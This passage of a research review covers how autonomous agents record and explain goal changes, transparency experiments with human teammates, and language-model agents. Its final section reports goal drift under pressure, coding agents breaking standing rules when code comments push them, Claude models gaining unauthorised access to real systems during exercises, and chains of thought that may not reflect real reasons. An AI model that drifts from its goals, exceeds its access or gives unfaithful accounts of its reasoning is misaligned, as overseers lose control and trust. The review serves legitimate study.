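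Dannenhauer and colleagues describe how an agent might explain a new goal by working backwards through its record. It could give the diagnosis ("there is an obstacle"), then the discrepancy ("action 7 failed"), and then its reason for choosing the plan that contained action 7. They suggest starting with a general answer, such as "I detected an unresolvable discrepancy", and giving details when the person asks. That order follows the agent's internal structure, but a supervisor in a hurry would probably prefer to hear about the obstacle first.

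### What existing frameworks store

Goal-driven autonomy already produces all four parts of the record, since they correspond to its four steps. But the basic model doesn't require the agent to keep them once it has chosen a goal. Dannenhauer and colleagues think the agent needs a general trace of its behaviour and a way to show why a discrepancy mattered. For the second, they suggest a dependency graph, which links each action to the parts of the goal that the agent can't achieve without it. If the robot can't open a fire door, the graph could show that four rooms on the map depend on opening it.

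The Goal Lifecycle, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, stores more information about each goal. In 2014, Roberts and colleagues proposed keeping a "goal memory" alongside the goal nodes. This is a table with a row for each goal and columns for its priority, inertia, stage and measures such as cost and risk. They expected to need more columns, such as one for the parent goal each goal came from. But priorities depend on the agent's current state and can change at any time. Unless the agent saves old versions of the table, the priorities at 15:00 won't show why the agent turned west at 14:02.

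*Goal Lifecycle Networks for Robotics* (Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal node as holding "the history and future commitments for a goal", which comes close to goal provenance. In one demonstration, the system directs six simulated police, ambulance and fire agents after a disaster. Goals are ordered so that ambulances dig out buried agents before civilians. The system can take an ambulance off a lower-ranked goal and return that goal to the pool to wait for an agent.

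If someone asked why the ambulance had left a buried civilian, the system could cite this ordering. The reason Roberts and colleagues give for it is that freeing agents first leaves more of them able to work. But an ordering stores only which goal comes first, so to justify leaving the civilian, the system would also have to store the reason.

The Lifecycle can also delete records too soon. In the 2014 model, dropping a goal causes the agent to "forget" it, although a designer can have the agent save some information first. In the disaster demonstration, the system removes the goal of exploring a building from memory once an agent has explored it. That does little harm when the building is finished, but if the rescue robot dropped its mapping goal and deleted the node, it would lose its record of the goal the engineer wants to ask about.

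The third framework treats a goal change as an operation on goals, much as an action is an operation on the world. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) lists operations such as formulating a goal, delegating it to another agent, and changing it to a similar one. For example, an agent that can't place block B stably on block A may settle for placing B on A, stable or not. An agent could store the sequence of operations it performed, and MIDCA, an architecture from this line of work, already keeps a trace of its goal selections, discrepancies and diagnoses. But some goal changes happen at a higher level, where the agent reasons about its own reasoning, and that level needs its own trace.

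The agent would explain such a substitution by citing how its concepts of the two goals are related, but that wouldn't show that the substitute is good enough for the team. If the robot replaced "map every room" with "map every corridor", the two goals would be closely related, but the medics might need a map of the rooms.

Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, notes that many methods for explaining agents assume a single goal or several independent ones. The map and the caller compete for the same robot, so such a method would leave out the conflict the engineer is asking about.

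### GRIM's single measure

GRIM, the disaster-relief system that tracks how much of each survey its vehicles have left, shows that measure to its operator. It uses one limit for how much of the search pattern the goal allows to remain unsearched at each moment, and another for how far the plan may fall behind its own forecast.

Suppose the vehicles have an hour to search 12 km of airport. At 30 minutes, the predicted distance left is 6 km, the plan's limit is 7 km and the goal's limit is 9 km. If 7.5 km remain, the vehicles have passed only the plan's limit, so GRIM tries to adjust the plan or the goal. If 9.5 km remain, GRIM marks the goal as failed and drops it. The operator can check either decision against one chart.

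The chart justifies dropping the goal if the operator accepts the goal's limit, but it doesn't show why the limit is 9 km. It also measures only surveying, so GRIM can use it to compare surveying an airport with surveying an office building, but not to compare making a map with responding to a voice in the west wing.

### Model reconciliation

An agent's full record may be far too long to read out, so the agent has to choose which facts to mention. Dannenhauer and colleagues point to Chakraborti and colleagues' work on model reconciliation, in which the agent chooses the facts by comparing its model of the task with the human's.

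Let M_R be the agent's model, M_h the human's, and π the plan that the agent chose because it was best in M_R. The agent looks for the smallest set of corrections E, all taken from M_R, that makes π the best plan in the human's model too:

minimise |E| subject to cost(π, M_h + E) = min over all plans π′ of cost(π′, M_h + E)

Suppose the drone has three routes home. The eastern route takes 14 minutes and the western one 15. The route across the water takes 10, but the drone counts it as 16 because of the danger. The supervisor knows about this preference, so she expects the drone to take the eastern route. She doesn't know that a fire is blocking that route or that the drone has only 12 minutes of fuel.

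| Corrections the drone gives | Best route in the supervisor's model |
|---|---|
| None | East (14) |
| Fire only | West (15) |
| Fuel only | Across the water (16) |
| Both | Across the water (16) |

The smallest sufficient explanation is "I had 12 minutes of fuel left." The drone can leave out the fire, although the fire is more dramatic and partly caused the shortage. If the supervisor wants to know why the fuel was low, she has to ask, because the method explains only why the drone chose this plan over the others. A different question may need different facts.

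An explanation this short may stop working when she learns more. Suppose the drone also knew that a tailwind would cut the western route to 11 minutes, and that smoke there was dangerous enough to add a penalty of 6. If she later hears about the tailwind but not the smoke, she will think the drone should have gone west. A stricter version of the method looks for an explanation that no further fact in the agent's model can overturn. Here the drone would have to mention both the fuel and the smoke.

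A designer can apply this method to goal changes by replacing the routes with candidate goals and the routes' costs with the goals' values. The agent then finds the fewest facts that would make its new goal look best to the supervisor. It needs a good estimate of what she already believes, or it will tell her facts she knows and omit ones she doesn't.

The method also assumes that the agent's model is correct and the human's needs correcting. If the supervisor knows that another crew is in the west wing but the robot does not, the robot should correct its own model. A robot that only looked for changes to her model would try to persuade her that its mistaken model was right.

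The assumption is a bigger problem when the dispute is about values. Suppose the robot and the supervisor agree on every fact. One person in the west wing is in serious danger, and eight people with painful but less serious injuries will wait an extra hour if the map is late. The robot gives the danger a weight of 10 and each hour of pain a weight of 1, so it compares 10 with 8 and goes west. The supervisor gives each hour of pain a weight of 2, so she compares 10 with 16 and would have finished the map.

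Model reconciliation can find the smallest change that would make her agree, which is to lower her weight for pain from 2 to 1. If the robot tells her its own weight for pain, she will understand its choice and may predict the next one, but she has no reason to adopt that weight. To justify its choice, the robot would need a reason she accepts, such as a triage rule that puts immediate danger to life first. If the team has no such rule, the robot has explained its choice but not justified it.

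### Letting a teammate challenge a premise

Argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons and the objections to them, gives the supervisor a way to object to the agent's reasons. In its simplest formal version, a program has a set of arguments and a list of which attack which. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes.

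For the rescue robot, the exchange might go like this:

- A (robot): someone needs help in the west wing, so I should go there.
- B (supervisor): another crew is in the west wing, so the voice is theirs.
- C (robot): that crew reported leaving at 13:50.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it, which defeats B and lets the program accept A. The robot should go west. Then the supervisor adds D, which says that the crew went back in at 14:00. D defeats C, which restores B, and B defeats A. The robot should now carry on with the map, and both it and the supervisor can see that the decision depended on the crew's movements.

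In model reconciliation, the robot chooses what to correct in the supervisor's model, whereas here the supervisor can also correct the robot. Aha's group planned to build agents that could argue against a goal or ask the operator why they should pursue it. Langley considers research on argumentation relevant because it shows how a system can support its conclusions with evidence, though he says the work he cites doesn't deal with goal-directed agents.

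The basic version doesn't settle disputes about values either. "The caller is in danger" and "eight people are in pain" would attack each other, and the program would accept neither. Some versions label each argument with the value it serves, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The supervisor's argument wins if she ranks relieving pain first, and the robot's wins if the incident plan ranks saving life first. The team still has to decide whose ranking counts, but the program can show that its members disagree about the ranking and not about the crew.

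A refusal requires a different kind of evidence. If the robot says it can't map the east wing safely, it should show that it looked for a safe way and found none. Dannenhauer and colleagues note that an agent generally can't prove that no plan exists, because there are too many possibilities. They suggest that the person propose alternatives and the agent test them. The engineer might ask, "What if you go through the loading bay?", and the robot would plan that route and report that the route crosses a cracked floor. If one of her suggestions works, the robot can map the wing, and if several fail, she has better grounds for accepting the refusal.

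### When to give the justification

The drone could have told its supervisor before take-off that it prefers to avoid water. This would have taken a minute or so, and she could have told it that this water was safe to cross. An agent should state its standing preferences and priorities before a mission starts, because it already knows them and nobody has yet relied on the wrong ones. But it can't go through every possible event in advance, and asking the supervisor to approve each contingency would delay the mission.

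The fire and the crash could come up only in flight. A supervisor tracking the drone may ask why it has turned, or the drone may tell her first, so that she can correct a mistake in time. Dannenhauer and colleagues warn that this can lead to unnecessary supervision, with the operator questioning every small deviation, even those that don't affect the result. During the task, the drone could explain only the changes that affect a teammate's work. It should tell those teammates when it drops a goal anyway, and a one-sentence justification adds little to the message.

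At a debriefing, everyone has time to go through the full record, and the supervisor can change the robot's priorities before the next mission. But by then the engineer has already lost the map, and misunderstandings may have built up. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that a person might decide the robot is untrustworthy and stop using it rather than ask the tens or hundreds of questions needed to understand what it did.

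Waiting until the debriefing also makes storage harder, because an agent may have taken thousands of actions and changed its goal several times since anyone last spoke to it. Dannenhauer and colleagues ask whether the agent should store the alternative plans behind each decision or save effort by working out explanations only when someone asks for them.

An agent can safely work out its reasons later only if it has saved what it believed at the time. Suppose the caller turned out to be a survivor. If the robot reconstructs its decision from what it knows at the debriefing, it will put the chance of a survivor at 100%, and going west will look obviously right. At 14:02 it had put the chance at 70%, and going west was only slightly better than finishing the map.

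## Do people work better with an agent that shows or explains its goals?

The engineer's screen could show everything the robot recorded at 14:02, including the voice, the 70% and the two goals it considered. That might make her trust the robot more. It might also help her rely on it appropriately, by accepting its decisions when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong, and help the team get people out sooner. One of these effects can occur without the others. If the display persuades her to accept a bad decision, she trusts the robot more but relies on it less appropriately, and the medics lose their map.

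### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues set out the model behind much of this research in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They call an agent transparent if its display helps an operator understand its intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model adapts Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. The examples in the last column are invented.

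| Level | What the display shows | Rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | "Going to the west wing. Map suspended." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "I heard a voice. No crew has reported being there." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and how uncertain they are | "70% chance of a survivor. Map 20 minutes late." |

A display doesn't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The engineer can decide whether to hold back the medics once she knows the map will be 20 minutes late.

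They also say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency. Their aim is calibrated trust, so a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower trust in it. Overriding a correct suggestion is "disuse", and accepting a wrong one is "misuse".

Even level 1 can take some engineering. In CAN, a language for programming agents, the standard rules discard completed and failed tasks in the same way, so a display couldn't show the engineer which had happened. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, extended the language to mark each task as pending, active, successful or failed. The agent also reports its estimated progress, such as 75% at the third of four steps. If it then has to switch to a five-step plan, it reports 40% at the second step.

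That figure is in steps, not minutes, so the engineer may not be able to tell from it when to expect her map. Also, none of the four labels quite fits a goal that the robot has started and then postponed. Archibald and colleagues formally verified the extension on a model of a delivery drone, but didn't test it with people.

### The squad member's display

Several experiments tested the model on displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated vehicle that infers soldiers' goals. In the first, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the vehicle cross a map and answered questions about it. One group saw only the state of its battery and other resources. Another also saw zones that could help or endanger it, such as rough ground or likely shelling. The third saw those zones plus the vehicle's predicted resources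 and how certain the information was.

| Average | Status only | With zones | With zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to questions every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust before, out of 77 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after, out of 77 | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

Boyce and colleagues had predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although the original model does not include this prediction. On one trust scale, trust rose only in the middle group. The pattern of change differed between groups on that scale (p = 0.045), but did not differ significantly on a second trust scale (p = 0.677). Workload didn't differ significantly.

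The two groups with zones did far better than the first group when asked why a resource had fallen (86% and 79%, against 31%), but the first group's display didn't contain the answer. Adding predictions and uncertainty made no significant difference to scores on the questions that only the two groups with zones could answer.

Later results were more favourable. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared four displays and found that trust and situation awareness were highest when the display included predicted outcomes. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people watch the robot while looking out for threats. They again understood the robot better and trusted it more with the fuller displays. Neither experiment found a difference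 in workload.

In the project's last study, a robot's mistakes mattered more than its explanations, according to the Army Research Laboratory's summary, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). Participants watched simulated soldiers and the robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, which the robot sometimes misunderstood. The robot always gave its reasons and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic.

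People who saw the robot make an error trusted it less, however much it explained. They kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no further mistakes, although their ratings slowly recovered. More detailed explanations raised trust only in how the robot collected or filtered information. So a fuller explanation might help the engineer trust what the robot heard without making her trust its decision to go west.

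In these experiments, people watched the robot but couldn't redirect it. How well they understood what it was doing could vary, but they had no chance to accept or overrule its decisions.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Chen, Barnes and colleagues concluded that performance consistently improved with transparency in the squad member experiments and in others where people planned missions for unmanned vehicles. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a wider review, is less encouraging. It examines 17 experiments, eight of them based on the three-level model, and groups them by what people had to do.

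Transparency had the clearest benefits when people responded to an agent's proposals. In several of these experiments, operators with more transparent displays were better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones, though in one experiment they took longer. Transparency also helped in some experiments where people supervised an agent and could take over. Van de Merwe and colleagues found little evidence that it improved performance when people only monitored the agent.

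In two experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators received information about individual components of the plant. They responded faster to faults in one experiment and achieved more of their goals in the other. In a third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and extra screens showed what it was doing. The screens didn't improve performance, and with them, operators detected fewer deviations and checked the system less. This experiment is the closest to supervising an agent with its own goals, and it suggests that people may watch an agent's account of its work instead of checking the work itself.

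The evidence has other weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

A 2024 experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, supports the finding about proposals. People given more transparent advice used it more accurately and made correct decisions faster. They also reported less workload and more trust. Telling them how confident the system was did not improve their accuracy. If that holds for rescue teams, telling the engineer that the system is "70% sure" may help less than giving the reasons behind that figure.

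But a reason can also make bad advice more persuasive. A 2023 paper, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, notes that transparency usually improves people's decisions, but that some studies found no benefit or found that people became too ready to agree. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues of trust in a simulated drone swarm. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency made them better at rejecting its mistakes.

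### Seeing what the agent thinks you want

A display can also show what the agent believes about its teammate's goal. The rescue robot might show the medics that it thinks they are leaving, so they can correct it. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested such a display in an online game.

The player controls a worker who has to reach one of four numbered stations. A software "fetcher" must bring the right tool there, but has to infer which station the player is heading for from her moves. Whenever she moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. It commits to a station once its probability passes 0.95. If two stations are left at 50% each and the player steps away from only one, the other rises to 0.5/0.525, or about 95.2%, and the fetcher commits to it. The pair's score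 is the number of steps until the fetcher joins the worker at the station.

Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people and analysed data from 279 after removing incomplete data, failed attention checks and outliers. One group never saw the fetcher's beliefs, a second always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and a third could see this information by pressing a button. Everyone played four scenarios of increasing difficulty, three times each.

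| Outcome | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | 0.036 | 0.965 |
| Time taken | 0.075 | 0.928 |
| Satisfaction | 2.24 | 0.11 |
| Workload | 1.455 | 0.235 |

None of these differences is significant. The F value for steps implies that the display explained about 0.03% of the variation in steps between players, so a larger sample would probably not reveal a useful effect in this game. In the third group, how often people pressed the button was not significantly related to their satisfaction or performance.

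The paper's title says that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception", a claim based on players' written comments. Among players who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% described confusion about its behaviour. Among those who always saw them, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it, for example to "coax" it towards a toolbox. Among players with the button, 45% still complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

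That is weak evidence of a benefit. ChatGPT was prompted to find differences between the groups' comments, and one of the researchers reviewed its analysis. Amitai and colleagues report no statistical test of these percentages. They write that the display may help build trust, but they didn't measure trust. The comments suggest that players understood the fetcher better and tried new tactics, but those tactics didn't save any steps.

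### Seeing what the agent intends to do

In other experiments, people see the agent's own intentions. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play 50 short games of the cooking game Overcooked with a software partner. Half of the participants could see the partner's intentions, from its overall aim down to its next movement.

Those players trusted their partner more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more (p = 0.019). Their scores were no better (F = 0.815, p = 0.370), and they pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046), which Le Guillou and colleagues interpret as greater willingness to leave work to the partner. That could be a gain, since the players got similar scores for less effort. But players who did more generally scored higher, so some may have left too much to a partner that ran on a basic planning algorithm.

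Amitai and colleagues cite a similar result from Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), who studied people and robots working together on remote manipulation. Sharing intentions increased trust and the perceived quality of the collaboration but did not significantly improve performance.

In an experiment by Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020), reported in *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*, people performed better when they could see the team's plan. Each of the 16 participants joined three software marines in the strategy game StarCraft to guard a messenger on the way to a base. Eight saw live diagrams of the team's current plan, with their own next task marked. The others had written instructions to defend the west side and keep the team in view.

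| What the participant had to do | With diagrams, out of 8 | Without, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 | 7 |
| Not go east when an enemy attacked there | 7 | 2 |
| Move north-west to fill the gap a teammate left | 7 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the north | 7 | 0 |
| Return to formation | 6 | 6 |
| Fight while moving east with the team | 6 | 0 |
| Fight the attacker from the south-east | 6 | 0 |

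The sample is tiny, but a split of seven to nothing would arise by chance only about 14 times in 10,000. Most participants without diagrams ran east at the first attack. They told the researchers afterwards that they remembered their instructions but thought the surprise attack had made the original strategy useless. The diagrams showed that the team had a current plan for the attack. The engineer could make the same mistake if she saw the robot turn west and assumed the whole plan had failed.

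However, only the group with diagrams learned that a teammate had left a gap and that they should fill it. This group had also practised reading the diagrams beforehand. The experiment is good evidence for telling people what to do next when a plan changes, but it can't show whether explaining the agents' reasons would have helped.

### Why did only some displays help?

Amitai and colleagues suggest that brief moments of overload could have cancelled out the benefit of their display. A questionnaire after the game could miss such moments, but workload is probably not the main reason the display showed no benefit. The StarCraft diagrams helped even though they were more complicated than highlighted stations. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one of those, people looked at the fuller display for longer. The other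 experiments that reported on workload found no change or a reduction.

Time pressure doesn't explain the results well either. It might explain why scores didn't change in Overcooked, where a player with 50 seconds to cook has little time to read about her partner's intentions. But the display in the fetcher game didn't help even though the game counted steps rather than seconds, and the StarCraft display helped people during a fight.

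Designers can still avoid some time pressure by giving people information before the mission. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people prepared for a fast-paced surveillance task by reading about their software teammate, training with it, or doing neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. The most useful information covered how the agent made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. People who trained with the agent were more willing to experiment but felt they understood less about how it worked.

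The mixed results are better explained by whether the information could change what someone did. In StarCraft, the diagrams directed participants to places they would not otherwise have gone. In the fetcher game, the player already knew her own goal and could work out much of what the fetcher believed from her own moves. She could use the display only to choose a path that made her goal clearer, and players without it were already trying to signal their goal early. This would also explain why transparency helps most when people have a proposal to accept or reject. But this explanation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, and none varied only the usefulness of the information.

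An AI coach called *Socratic* (2025) gives some support to this idea. It infers team members' intentions during a task and interrupts only when it predicts that advice will help. Teams scored higher with the coach, even after the researchers subtracted a penalty for the time its interruptions took. Team members' opinions of their robot teammate were largely the same with and without the coach, so performance and opinions of a robot can improve independently.

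The agent's error rate also affects what an experiment can detect. In this invented example, one display leads people to accept nearly every suggestion, while another helps them tell good ones from bad.

| Display | Accepts correct suggestions | Accepts wrong suggestions | Right decisions if agent is right 90% of the time | Right decisions if agent is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
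| None | 80% | 50% | 77% | 65% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 95% | 86% | 50% |
| Informative | 90% | 20% | 89% | 85% |

Both displays seem to work when the agent is right 90% of the time, and a small experiment could easily miss the difference between them. But the persuasive display does harm when the agent is right half the time. If the rescue robot's maps are more reliable than its goal changes, testing its display on mapping alone would do little to help the engineer decide whether to believe its reasons for going west.

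### What a team's score can hide

A team can score well because the person makes up for the agent's failures. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called constructive interdependence, which counts how often one teammate uses the result of another's action to help achieve the goal.

They describe each action a by its preconditions, pre(a), the facts that must be true before it, and its additions, add(a), the facts it makes true. Teammate j's action and teammate i's later action are interdependent when

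add(a_j) ⊆ pre(a_i)

In Overcooked, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true. The other cook can then pick it up. The pair of actions counts as constructive if it meets two more conditions:

- The onion ends up in a state that the goal requires, such as in a finished soup.
- The onion doesn't go in a loop. The first cook never gets it back in the same state, and the second cook didn't have it in that state before.

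Without the second condition, two cooks could raise their count by passing the same onion back and forth.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four software partners that other researchers had trained to work with strangers. In one kitchen neither player could make soup alone, and in the other cooperation was optional. The team's score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence in the first kitchen (0.81) but only weakly in the second (0.19), where the score was therefore a poor measure of whether the players were working together.

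The software partners failed to take up 70% to 98% of people's attempts to cooperate in the optional kitchen, depending on the partner, and 37% to 41% in the other kitchen. These figures may overstate the problem, because putting an onion on a shared counter counts as an attempt even if the player only wanted to free her hands. Passing things is also not always the best strategy, since a player can waste time waiting for help that never comes.

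The same problem shows up when programs play with copies of themselves. COLE and HSP both scored 120 in the optional kitchen, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP only 1.8. In preliminary experiments, adding a reward for constructive interdependence during training produced more of it without reducing task performance, but Biswas and colleagues haven't reported testing the retrained agents with people.

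This measure could help interpret results like those of Le Guillou and colleagues, whose players got similar scores while doing less. The display changed how the pair cooperated only if the players were using more of their partner's work rather than standing back.

In the rescue team, mapping a corridor makes "corridor mapped" true, which is a precondition for the engineer to clear it. Suppose the robot turns west and she sends a medic to sketch the corridor by hand. The team may still clear the wing on time and get the same score, but the count of constructive interdependencies between her and the robot will fall because she is no longer using its work. The count may also miss useful help from the robot. If the robot warned her early enough to send the medic, that message helped the team as much as a map would have, but it would count only if the designer had included messages among the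 objects that teammates can pass to each other.

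## What changes when the agent is a language model?

So far the rescue robot has kept its goals as data, so its designer could check the Goal Lifecycle's record at any moment to see whether the robot was pursuing the map goal or had deferred it. A robot run by a language model might have no such record. A language model generates text in response to its context, which is all the text it has received or produced. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a search engine or a motor controller, and adding each result to the context.

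The assigned goal is usually a few sentences in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts at the start of the context. The engineer could read those sentences to learn which goal the supervisor gave the robot. But she would have to infer which goal it was pursuing now from its actions and the whole context, because radio messages, sensor readings and its own earlier replies also affect what it does next.

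A human teammate might be unable to tell whether a language model has changed its goal or made a mistake. A planning agent performs an operation when it drops a goal, and it can log that operation, but a language model may start doing something else without performing any such operation.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long task. It doesn't have to start with a discrepancy or a decision, so there may be no moment when the agent has a goal change to report to its teammates.

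In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt gave each model one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

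Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received stakeholder emails and news articles that argued for the other goal. Once a model gave in, further articles praised its new strategy. None of these messages ordered a model to change its goal.

Let φ_b be the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal when nobody pressures it, and φ_e the share under pressure. The drift score is

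GD = φ_b − φ_e

or zero if the difference is negative. A model whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. All four models drifted significantly less when the prompt added that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other goal.

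In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though after the longest profit phases it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. The other models also drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones. A rescue robot with this weakness might go back to mapping but leave its drone circling the west wing.

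To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Most drift scores fell, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

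### Drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored the portfolio a model held at each step, so that a model could recover:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 · (B_system − B_misaligned) / B_total

Here B_system is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, and B_misaligned is the money in stocks that don't. For a fully invested fund, the score is the share of money in stocks that don't fit the goal. With 70 in stocks that fit and 30 in stocks that don't, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

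Every model except GPT-4o mini, which the researchers retested for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

After a handover with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. In a second setting with an emergency room queue, most models recovered well from the same kind of handover. Drift isn't always inherited, then, but a team that replaces one agent with another partway through a task should check what the new agent learns from the old one's record.

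In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In one case, the rule told the agent to save time by relying on a cached login check, and comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it had broken the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it hardly drifted from the rule.

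The other two agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, mostly kept to both versions of that rule. Haiku drifted in other tests when comments appealed to privacy or security. Grok drifted the opposite way in one test, exporting personal data despite a rule to anonymise it. Anyone with access to the code could write the comments that put pressure on the agents, so an outsider could use such comments to divert an agent, much as he might lure the rescue robot away with a recorded cry for help.

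### When should an agent depart from its goal?

These scores count every departure from the assigned goal as a failure. In the emergency room, the model's assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the model faced pressure to treat the sickest first. A model that moved a critically ill, uninsured patient up the queue would therefore score worse than one that let the patient wait.

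This test is a reasonable way to measure whether a model follows instructions, but the rescue robot would count as drifting whenever it turned west, whether or not there was a survivor. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence, as an open problem. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal maintenance, but none is standard.

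An agent can also keep a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. A supervisor who edits a robot's instructions should probably also tell the robot about the change.

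*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a more serious failure to reconsider. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. They came across signs that their surroundings were real, often discounted or misread them, and carried on with the task.

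Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued any goal beyond the exercise the evaluators had set, so a test for goal drift would probably have detected nothing wrong. In terms of goal-driven autonomy, the models noticed discrepancies and explained them away. The rescue robot would make the same mistake if it heard a voice and, because the supervisor had said the building was empty, decided that the voice must be a training recording.

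The instructions contributed to the behaviour because they contained false information about the internet and didn't specify which systems were in scope, but Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned. One model eventually concluded that its surroundings were real and stopped at once. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record, it carried on in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

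### Can we believe a model's account of its reasons?

If the engineer asks a language model why it turned west, she will almost certainly get a fluent answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, called a chain of thought. A planning agent's goal trace records the values the agent used to choose its goal. The language model's answer and chain of thought may look similar, but they are more text generated by the same model, and the reasons in them may not be the ones that drove its behaviour.

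Language models sometimes report accurately what they are doing. At the end of each run in one of their settings, Arike and colleagues asked the model which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted from its goal, never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named a wrong one in a large majority of runs. In the experiments by Saebo and colleagues, Grok told the user that it was exporting records "without anonymization".

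But a model can state the right goal and still fail to pursue it, as the models that kept their old stocks after a handover did. It can also break a rule without mentioning a plan to break it. Saebo and colleagues found such violations even without pressure, and suspect that the agents were simply failing to follow the rule.

The security incidents provide stronger evidence, because Anthropic tested whether a stated reason made any difference. In July, it had reported, based on the models' chains of thought, that they attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

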